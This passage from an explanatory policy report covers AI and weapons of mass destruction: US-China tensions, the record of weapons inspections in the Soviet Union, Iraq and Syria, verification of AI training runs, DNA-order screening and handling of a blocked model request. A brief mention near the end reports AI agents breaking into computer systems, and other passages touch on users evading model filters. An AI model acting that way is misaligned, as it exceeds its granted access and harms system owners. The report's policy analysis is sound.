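The same argument applies to China. In the white paper, Beijing promises to stay out of an AI arms race but also says it will keep developing its forces in line with global military trends. The section on military AI gives companies no role in setting limits. A Chinese developer would probably find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military and then sue the defence ministry.

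### Fear and containment

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. He also described a Chinese lead in the technology as a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In its reply, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fear-mongering", in the translation published in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

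The Global Times had a point, since the essay did combine a warning about AI with a plan for keeping China behind. Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, which is hard to get from a government one is trying to contain. Some Western critics doubt the argument for containment. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions in a paper Anthropic published in May, beginning with the idea that transformative AI will arrive within two years, leaving little time to settle the contest. If that assumption is wrong, the case for urgent restrictions weakens, but the case for biology filters is unaffected.

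Amodei's motives also don't determine whether the danger is real. Much of the evidence on AI and biology comes from people with no stake in Anthropic's success, and Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out concern about most of the models it tested. Chinese officials also warn about AI. The day after Amodei's essay, China's security chief, Chen Yixin, published one accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation and warning that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system and critical information infrastructure.

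Rivalry with China can also be used to argue against safety measures. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and in May he had postponed an order on testing models because he feared losing the American lead. Chinese critics are right that warnings of catastrophe can help the United States contain China, but a White House that wanted only to beat China would have little reason to support developer safeguards.

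### Chinese support for testing

Cai criticizes American policy but favors joint work on testing. She thinks China and the United States could look for common ways to evaluate models without touching commercial secrets or core technology. One question she wants them to ask is whether a model "lowers the threshold for biological and chemical weapons". In her view, each country should keep its sensitive biological data at home, but the two could agree on standards for judging dangerous biological abilities. She also proposes a system for notifying each other of accidents and serious security incidents, though she warns against expecting too much.

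Other Chinese experts want domestic testing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed that companies consult biosecurity specialists before publishing weights, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI designed their framework for developers to use on their own models. CACDA, the Chinese arms control association, endorsed a call for technical guardrails. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the American AI safety institute MIRI, points to the China AI Safety & Development Association, a Chinese counterpart to the testing institutes in Britain and the United States. It cites a Carnegie Endowment article on how some of China's leading AI thinkers set up the association.

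These proposals accept that developers should test their models and ask that outsiders have a say in the tests. Any joint test would still need an exception to current practice. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since June companies have faced the risk that the US government will treat giving a foreign tester access to a model as an export.

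## Could inspections detect AI-assisted weapons work?

Treaty inspectors could visit military laboratories that AI companies can't see into, and governments have half a century of evidence on how much such visits reveal. A treaty can reduce the danger only if someone notices a violation, shows who is responsible and gets them to stop, and governments have rarely done all three.

### The Soviet Union and Iraq

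Foreign governments learned most of what they knew about the Soviet programme from people who left it. Western officials suspected that a weapons site had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation, tainted meat, plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian front, left for the United States in 1992.

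Proving where the anthrax came from took even longer. In the early 1990s Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the leak. It could document more than 60 deaths, while New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a 2019 account by an American official, puts the toll at more than 100.

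According to that account, Russia has never properly declared that it ended the programme, and Vladimir Putin's government has gone back to denying that the programme existed. Russia says it complies with the BWC. American officials have raised the matter for years without getting an answer they accept, and the treaty gives them no right to inspect.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council let inspectors in Iraq enter any site, interview staff and destroy what they found. Their best evidence on biological weapons came from purchase records. Foreign suppliers confirmed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow microbes. Its hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that, and Iraq could not account for much of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons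 programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to filling weapons with the agents.

Inspectors visited Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, when Iraq presented it as an animal-feed factory. Even with nearly unlimited access, they needed about four years, trade records and a defector to establish the plant's purpose. They supervised its destruction in 1996. Iraq was also a defeated country under sanctions, which gave inspectors more leverage than any treaty could give them over China, Russia or the United States.

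A second group of UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, relying partly on an informant's account of mobile biological laboratories that did not exist. The inspectors were closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, but no number of inspections could prove that Iraq was hiding nothing.

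### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of its arsenal, which other countries shipped out and destroyed under OPCW supervision. But the declaration was incomplete, and Syria amended it repeatedly as OPCW staff found traces of undeclared chemicals.

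In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Impurities in the samples matched material from Syria's declared stock, which helped a joint UN and OPCW team conclude that the government was responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that year. In 2018 CWC members gave the OPCW its own power to name attackers, a decision China still objects to, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

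None of this made the government give up what it had left. That became possible only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In its October 2026 statement to the OPCW, the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions that August and the return of Syria's rights. It said the remaining work includes destroying the rest of the programme and finding out who ordered past attacks. Syria is the best example of inspectors detecting violations, since they found the gaps and traced the sarin, but enforcement was poor because a permanent member of the Security Council protected the culprit.

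### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No CWC member has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, although several have publicly accused others of violations. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, the treaty's negotiators meant the inspections as a deterrent. An accuser has several reasons not to request one.

A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must name a site, which may reveal how it learned about the place. The inspected state can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and can limit what they see once inside. A small stock could be gone by then. A search that finds nothing also embarrasses the accuser and may help a guilty state. In 1993, before the treaty took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the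 *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese officials have cited the incident ever since.

Governments also have easier options. After the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison, which required no access to Russia. In 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Moscow about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and Navalny's death, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies involvement.

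Nobody can tell how many violations the threat of a challenge inspection has prevented. The Salisbury case suggests that the threat does little to deter violations involving small quantities. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile about six months before the attack, and years of routine visits to declared sites had not exposed the agent that Britain says Russia used.

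For biological weapons, the main international tool is the UN Secretary-General's power to send experts to investigate alleged use. This power also covers chemical weapons, and the General Assembly approved the procedures for it in 1990. Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of those procedures in October 2026, and nobody had updated them since 1990, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Science has advanced enough since 1990 to justify a review. But the Secretary-General can act without a Security Council vote, and a review that ended this power would expose investigators to the veto that stopped the team in Syria.

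### What AI changes

These cases show which signs gave earlier programmes away, and AI would weaken some of them more than others.

| Sign | Where it mattered | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| People who talk | Pasechnik, Alibek, Hussein Kamel | A programme may need fewer specialists, so there are fewer possible defectors |
| Purchases | Iraq's growth medium | Bulk production still needs supplies, but early work may need fewer orders |
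| Buildings | Al Hakam | Sites may be smaller, or a customer may rent an automated laboratory elsewhere |
| Records | Gaps in Syria's declarations | Design work may exist only as files, and a cheat can produce consistent false records more cheaply |
| Illness | The Sverdlovsk map | Victims still form a pattern, but an unfamiliar design may have no known relative to compare it with |

AI may hinder detection most by reducing the number of potential witnesses. Biopreparat employed thousands of people, and a few of them were enough to expose it. A programme that replaced most of its scientists with AI and automated equipment would have fewer people who could reveal it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) describes AI as shortening work that once took years of specialist expertise and costly laboratories. Expertise and laboratories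 are also signs of a weapons programme that outsiders might notice.

Biological work was hard to inspect even before AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and investigate any shortfall. In UNODA's anniversary volume on the BWC, Kirsten Angeles, James Revill and Ryan Teo explain that this kind of accounting works badly for organisms that occur in nature and multiply by themselves. A small missing amount means little when a laboratory can regrow it. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls pathogen lists and site inspections "increasingly inadequate" given AI and new biotechnology.

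Some experts now think true verification may be impossible because a drug laboratory can look just like a weapons laboratory, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Inspectors in Iraq got around this problem by comparing what the country bought with what it said it was making. Experts also disagree about what verification should achieve. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked four specialists from India, Canada, Russia and the United States to define it, and their views differed.

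Suppose a future BWC agency visited 100 of 1,000 declared sites each year, chosen at random. A government hiding weapons work at one of those sites would have a 10% chance of a visit in any year and about a 65% chance over ten years. If visitors noticed something wrong one time in five, the chance of exposure over the decade would be about 18%. Random visits would not cover undeclared sites, where exposure would depend on a tip-off and members' willingness to act on it.

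An 18% risk might deter a government with a good reputation, but would do little to deter one already under sanctions. That is a weak deterrent, but model refusals do even less to restrain a state that can train its own model or download someone else's. A state that wants a reliable weapon must also produce the agent, test it and prepare a way to use it. AI has so far helped much more with planning than with this physical work, and a military programme of any size would still need staff, suppliers and buildings. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of detecting larger state programmes, and some chance of detecting small ones if a witness comes forward.

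Inspections have almost no chance of detecting a lone attacker, whose work would not appear in any state's declarations. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried to use anthrax two years earlier, but with a harmless vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from the cult's building, and officials took a fluid sample, but scientists identified the bacteria in it only years later. Only local police and health officials were in a position to recognise the physical signs.

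Verification could also help with accusations such as Russia's about laboratories in Ukraine. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that the UN said in March 2022 it had no information about a BWC violation there, and that such a dispute does not automatically lead to an inspection. Moscow might have rejected inspectors' findings, but they would have given other governments more to judge by than the two sides' claims.

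Any such inspection system would cost far more than members of the Biological Weapons Convention now spend. Angeles and her colleagues put the Convention's budget at $2.1 million a year, while the OPCW spends more than €70 million. Many Asian and Pacific governments support a binding protocol without a clear idea of what it would require of them. The Working Group's draft calls for members to run trials with industry, which would at least replace some guesses about cost and intrusion with measurements.

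### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to "reckless experiments" overseas that he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic, and said he hoped the UN would play "a constructive role". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal, and the US government published no accompanying plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

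The next public explanation came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event for BWC delegates in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, the first being "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in and improve their yearly confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, and monitor supply chains. He said it could also help detect and investigate outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

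Most of these would help a government keep order at home rather than check on another government. DiNanno said in his last paragraph that verification needed "new thinking", but he did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to that month's Working Group session.

American officials have not specified what data a verification system would use. DiNanno's list implies yearly reports, scientific papers, trade records, disease data and DNA orders, and each source has gaps. A record 113 governments submitted a yearly report in 2024, but most of the reports are not public. Companies treat their order records as confidential. A hidden programme wouldn't publish its results, so software that scanned papers would mostly flag countries that publish their pathogen research. The United States publishes a great deal of it and might be flagged more than any other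 country.

Washington also hasn't explained how it would deal with false alarms. At the December event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how officials would make sure the system worked and keep public confidence in it, and the speakers avoided the question. If the software read a million biology papers a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, governments would have 1,000 false leads to sort through each year. BWC members have used the treaty's formal consultation procedure only twice in its history. A false alarm here could become another *Yinhe* incident, which is far more serious than a chatbot wrongly refusing to answer a user. A flag could sensibly prompt a private question to the government concerned, with inspections only if the answer was unconvincing.

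Ownership may be the hardest problem. Fluegel suggests presenting the project to Trump as a way to export American AI, for instance by giving poorer countries tools for medical research and for their BWC reports. This might hold his interest and could satisfy some demands for cooperation under Article X, but it would also make other governments less likely to trust the results. Whoever trains the system influences what it flags as suspicious, and China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on software that the United States controlled. If the system were run jointly, members would have to agree on its data, its tests and who could see the output.

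Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel, yet in December it blocked the agenda of the annual BWC meeting, which lasted one day instead of three. China seems not to have replied directly, and in its official statements that autumn it repeated its request for a binding protocol. The closest thing to a Chinese view on the technology comes from Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University, in the UNODA volume. They think AI could analyse large datasets and detect "irregular biological research activities", and that genetic methods could trace samples to their origin. But they want these tools to serve a legally binding mechanism under multilateral control. Chinese and American experts could probably agree on much of the software but would disagree about who runs it and whether anyone has to cooperate.

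NTI responded to the speech with proposals that depend much less on AI. It wants a stronger secretariat, regular scientific reviews, and assessments of how well each country carries out the Convention, modelled on the World Health Organization's reviews of readiness for health emergencies. These steps would be easier to agree on, but they would measure a government's laws and preparations more than its honesty. Fluegel warned in early December 2025 that the opening Trump created was closing for lack of follow-up, and the American delegation's later caution about binding measures suggests he was right.

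### Checking the AI itself

Governments could instead verify how developers build and release powerful models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, examines how rival states could do this without exposing each other's secrets. One rule it discusses would require developers, before releasing a new model widely, to test whether it increases access to weapons of mass destruction.

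Inspectors would have to check that a developer's declared work followed the rules and that the developer did no undeclared work. CWC inspectors face the same two tasks at chemical plants. Computing is easier to monitor than biology in some ways, because few companies make advanced AI chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and chips, unlike pathogens, don't multiply.

One method combines power meters with spot checks. The developer declares a training run, and sensors record how much electricity the chips used, which gives an estimate of the total computing. A separate set of machines that both sides trust repeats samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for less computing than the estimate, the chips also did something else. Other methods use security features inside the chips or devices that intercept the data passing between them.

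All of these technical methods have unsolved problems, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work need little new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, as it did in the Soviet Union and Iraq. Badly designed monitoring could also leak company secrets or concentrate power among the people who run it.

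Even a reliable system would only prove that a developer had followed the agreed rule. Governments would still need to know whether the required test measured the danger, and experts disagree about what present tests of weapons knowledge show. The methods also apply only to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They would cover the leading general-purpose models, including those whose developers plan to publish the weights, but would miss many biological AI tools, which need far less computing, and anyone who retrains a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

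## How could treaty duties and developer safeguards be joined?

Monitoring chips and training runs is useful only if governments have agreed on a rule for developers to follow, and no treaty contains one. Experts from rival countries have at least discussed what such a rule might cover. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) grew out of talks that INHR, an American-registered organisation with a Geneva office, holds with the Center for a New American Security. Participants come from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Fourteen organisations endorsed the 20 recommendations, among them Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The endorsers are not governments, and several recommendations only ask governments to "consider" a measure. Even so,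 the recommendations include elements of several ways to tie a treaty duty to the work developers already do.

### Laws that require testing

BWC members could agree at their 2027 review conference that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include a law on testing AI models. They would not have to amend the treaty, because review conferences already record shared readings of its text. Each member would then have to make its developers test, before release, whether powerful models can help people make weapons, and act on the results. The Security Council could create the same duty with a new resolution building on Resolution 1540. More modestly, the 1540 committee could ask about AI when it records what laws each state has, perhaps in its review due in late 2027.

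Such a law could draw on INHR's list, which recommends regular safety evaluations, with "appropriate consequences" when a model is found to have dangerous abilities. The list also recommends that governments consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice. For biological AI tools, it suggests a risk assessment before development begins, which could cover the small models that laws based on computing power miss. It covers only harms that could have global impact, so most developers would have little to do.

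National regulators would check the companies with little oversight of their own. No one verifies the yearly reports that states submit under the BWC, and the 1540 committee can't punish a state that lacks the required laws. The arrangement would require little of a country without AI developers, but other countries would need officials who can tell a good test from a bad one.

The European Union already has most of such a law, but China and the American federal government would have to write one. The American government would probably object, because its recent orders on AI have avoided compulsory approval. China would find it awkward to oppose a binding duty under the BWC, but its companies could no longer publish untested weights. Some developing countries have long disliked the Security Council making laws for all countries, and any single BWC member could block a new reading of Article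 IV. This design still needs fewer new institutions and procedures than any treaty protocol, and it would turn a company's promise to test into a duty that its government owes to other countries.

### A shared definition of danger

A law that requires testing must define what counts as failure. Companies now write their own standards and can change them, as Anthropic did in May 2026. The science mechanism in the Working Group's draft could set part of the standard by defining how much help with weapons is too much, and national regulators could write that definition into law. INHR recommends expert support for BWC members on AI risks and, separately, safety programmes based on capability thresholds, but it does not propose that the BWC's experts write the thresholds.

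At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese researchers, proposed a common wording that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. "Substantially" is as vague as the "significantly" and "meaningfully" in the companies' own definitions. A more exact threshold would name a harmless stand-in task, a type of user and a size of gain. For example, the threshold could be that novices with the model finish the task twice as often as novices with only the internet.

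That precision would be expensive, since even the Cambridge trial was too small to detect such a gain reliably. The experts would have to pay for much larger trials or accept cheaper tests that measure the danger less directly. They would also be slow, because a treaty body might meet a few times a year while companies release models every few weeks. They could reduce the delay by agreeing on which outcome counts as dangerous and letting national testers choose and update the tests.

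The treaty's own costs would be small, since the Working Group proposes only a slightly larger secretariat. Political agreement would be harder, because a consensus rule would let one expert block a threshold that hurt their country's companies. The United States has resisted broad mandates for the treaty's new bodies, and developers would lose control of a threshold that can delay their products. For chemical weapons, the OPCW would be the natural body to set the threshold, and its AI group has already suggested that the OPCW contribute to certification standards.

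### Audits on the chemical model

An AI version of the CWC's declarations and inspections would require a developer to declare any model above an agreed level of ability, along with its safety tests and safeguards. The national authority would pass a summary to an international body, whose auditors could check that the developer had tested the version it released, that the classifiers were running and that staff followed up on alarms. They could do most of this without reading users' conversations or copying the weights.

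The number of audits would be manageable. If 20 developers were each audited twice a year, and each audit took five people three weeks, the 40 audits would take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time auditors. The OPCW already plans several times as many inspections a year. Recruiting the auditors would be harder than funding them, since they would need to understand both virology and machine learning and be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing.

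A chemical inspector can check a declared quantity against the stock in a warehouse. An auditor of AI models would have test scores, and a company could pass by choosing easy tests, so the audits would depend on good shared thresholds. Auditors would also have to visit before a company published a model's weights, because they could not undo the release afterwards.

Companies would worry about trade secrets, as drug makers did in 2001. The US Senate would normally have to consent to a binding agreement, and the US government might treat foreign auditors' access to a model as an export. China, which opposed random visits to biological sites in the 1990s, would have to admit foreign auditors to companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. INHR only urges talks to "investigate international agreements". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for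 AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

National audits are much closer to being in place than an international body. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice already give the AI Office a report on each model, and the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors. If those auditors had to report to a government as well as to the company's board, officials would have an early trial of what an international body might do.

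### Testers who share methods

Government testing institutes could cooperate without a treaty. INHR advises governments to build their own teams for attacking models, and to share best practice on tests that cover models, robots and software tools working together. It warns testers against confirming a model's dangerous suggestion in a laboratory if doing so could create something dangerous, and recommends safe stand-ins instead.

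Institutes could exchange trial designs, harmless stand-in tasks and rules for grading refusals. They would withhold working jailbreaks, transcripts with dangerous answers and detailed lists of what a particular model does well. Some material, such as exam questions, falls between the two. The questions may be harmless, but developers who obtained them could train their models on the answers and ruin the test.

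Rival institutes can use open-weight models to check one another's methods. An American team and a Chinese team could run the same test on separate copies of Kimi K3 and compare the scores. Neither would need access to the other's secrets, and the export problem would probably not arise because the weights are already public. If the results differed widely, they would learn that the method was unreliable before anyone used it to judge a closed model.

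The American centre would need more money and political permission to do this well. In September President Trump said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Yet his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is therefore the design closest to what both governments say they will do, although it puts no duty on any developer.

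### Checking DNA orders

Changing the rules for AI models doesn't help against a model that someone has already downloaded. Synthesis screening still can, because a designed sequence has to be made into a molecule. Screening also suits both routes, since governments can require it as part of their duty to control weapons materials, and companies carry out the checks.

Screening of DNA orders began with companies. Chemists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software that DNA makers could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A supplier now typically compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether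 to fill the order.

Gammack, a DNA maker who wants binding rules, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Software is a small part of the cost because several good tools are free, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes, but investigating the orders they flag takes skilled staff.

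Screening that compares sequences with known threats works less well against AI-designed ones, and suppliers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) compared screening tools in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* and traced many disagreements to different definitions of a sequence of concern. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit that has championed screening. They think AI agents and new ways of assembling DNA have made many current checks inadequate without further work, and that screening could one day become less dependable than they had hoped.

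Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 show why coverage matters. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If four in five suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being stopped, but a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid screening entirely. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax, though it would be better to have no lax suppliers.

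### The new American rules

Leading AI companies support compulsory screening. On 3 June 2026, researchers, former officials and business leaders published an appeal for a law requiring American DNA makers to screen orders and keep records, reprinted as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Records matter because they may help an investigator spot a danger that is visible only across several orders. The AI companies stood to gain from a law that puts duties on another industry, but it would also protect people against models that no AI company controls.

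The White House acted before Congress did. Its 2024 framework told scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

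On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

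NIST will also attack the screening systems to find their weaknesses, so suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. AI developers in the United States face no comparable federal penalty for skipping a test of whether their models could help someone make a weapon.

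The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, including the amateurs that AI safeguards are mainly meant to stop. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report, collects other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but that its length limit leaves out pieces a determined attacker could use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without building it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part on time.

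A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close the largest gap. Sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, it would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers selling to American customers to screen orders and buyers. It would also add audits and simulated attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and extend it to sales abroad. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the idea has a fair chance of surviving the change because members of both parties support it.

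### Screening outside the United States

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread through trade without treaty negotiations. A foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American standards, and might then screen all its customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. But a supplier with no American customers has no reason to comply with American rules, and China might resist a system in which an American agency certifies Chinese companies. Hopkins recommends aligning the rules with international technical standards, which could make them easier for China to accept.

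China's Biosecurity Law covers purchases of listed equipment and materials, so a new AI-designed sequence might match nothing on the lists. The law also doesn't clearly oblige DNA makers to check every sequence customers send. Some companies in China go further voluntarily. GenScript, which makes DNA there, was an early member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. Chinese organisations have also endorsed INHR's call for rules covering DNA makers, their customers and desktop DNA synthesisers. Since China already accepts controls on biological equipment, a joint screening standard would probably be easier to negotiate than an audit of AI companies.

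### The US–China channel

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. It promised the next exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China added in its statement that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication. That phrase could cover weapons, but neither government's published account of the deal, as reported, names biological weapons. The list of shared dangers that includes them comes from the news agency AFP.

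Neither government has said what counts as an incident or who will handle reports on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. He thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Reports about biology would need the same arrangements.

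War on the Rocks compares the AI channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The precedent is encouraging because a narrow channel grew to cover new dangers. But a hotline only carries messages, and the AI channel also has no means of enforcement or verification.

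Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet published an account.

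Those accounts do not mention biological weapons either. Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons, but Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not mention biology in its account of the declaration. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

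### One blocked request

Suppose a virologist at a state institute abroad asks an American company's model for help with experiments on how a virus evades immunity. The classifier blocks the answer. The company finds that the user has hidden their location and that the institute has military links. The table shows how this case would be handled under today's rules and under a system that combined treaty duties with developer safeguards.

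| Stage | Who learns of it | Duty today | What a combined system would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the answer | The company's safety staff | None under the treaties | A shared threshold for cases serious enough to report |
| Staff suspect a weapons purpose | The company's government, if the company chooses | No clear duty, since a blocked answer causes no harm | A legal duty to tell a national contact point |
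| Officials look for other evidence | Police, health and intelligence agencies | Suppliers report flagged DNA orders that the new US policy covers | One office that sees reports from AI companies and DNA makers |
| Officials question the other state | Its diplomats | BWC members must consult on problems, but no rule says when | A named technical contact in each country |
| The other state denies wrongdoing | Other BWC members or the Security Council, if anyone complains | None to admit inspectors | A visit, if members agree on verification |

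A certified DNA maker has a clearer duty to report a suspicious order than an AI company has to report a suspicious conversation. Sentinel Bio wants to develop ways to warn the police of misuse, which it has begun to see as an essential complement to refusals. Companies could not report every blocked answer, because nearly all would involve innocent people. They would need several warning signs together, and even then, as Anthropic found, they might not be able to tell what the user intended. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Google has reported a user who tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon. A request like that is much easier to judge than one from a virologist.

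The American officials might find no other evidence, because a foreign institute can buy its DNA in its own country. Their best next step would be to ask the other government privately whether the project is its institute's and what it is for. INHR recommends that each government name an office to handle such technical questions from other governments. If the state were China, the officials could try the new incident channel, but a filter that worked as intended hardly fits the incidents Triolo describes. They would also have to decide how much of the conversation to reveal, since the details might expose the scientist or teach others how to avoid the filter.

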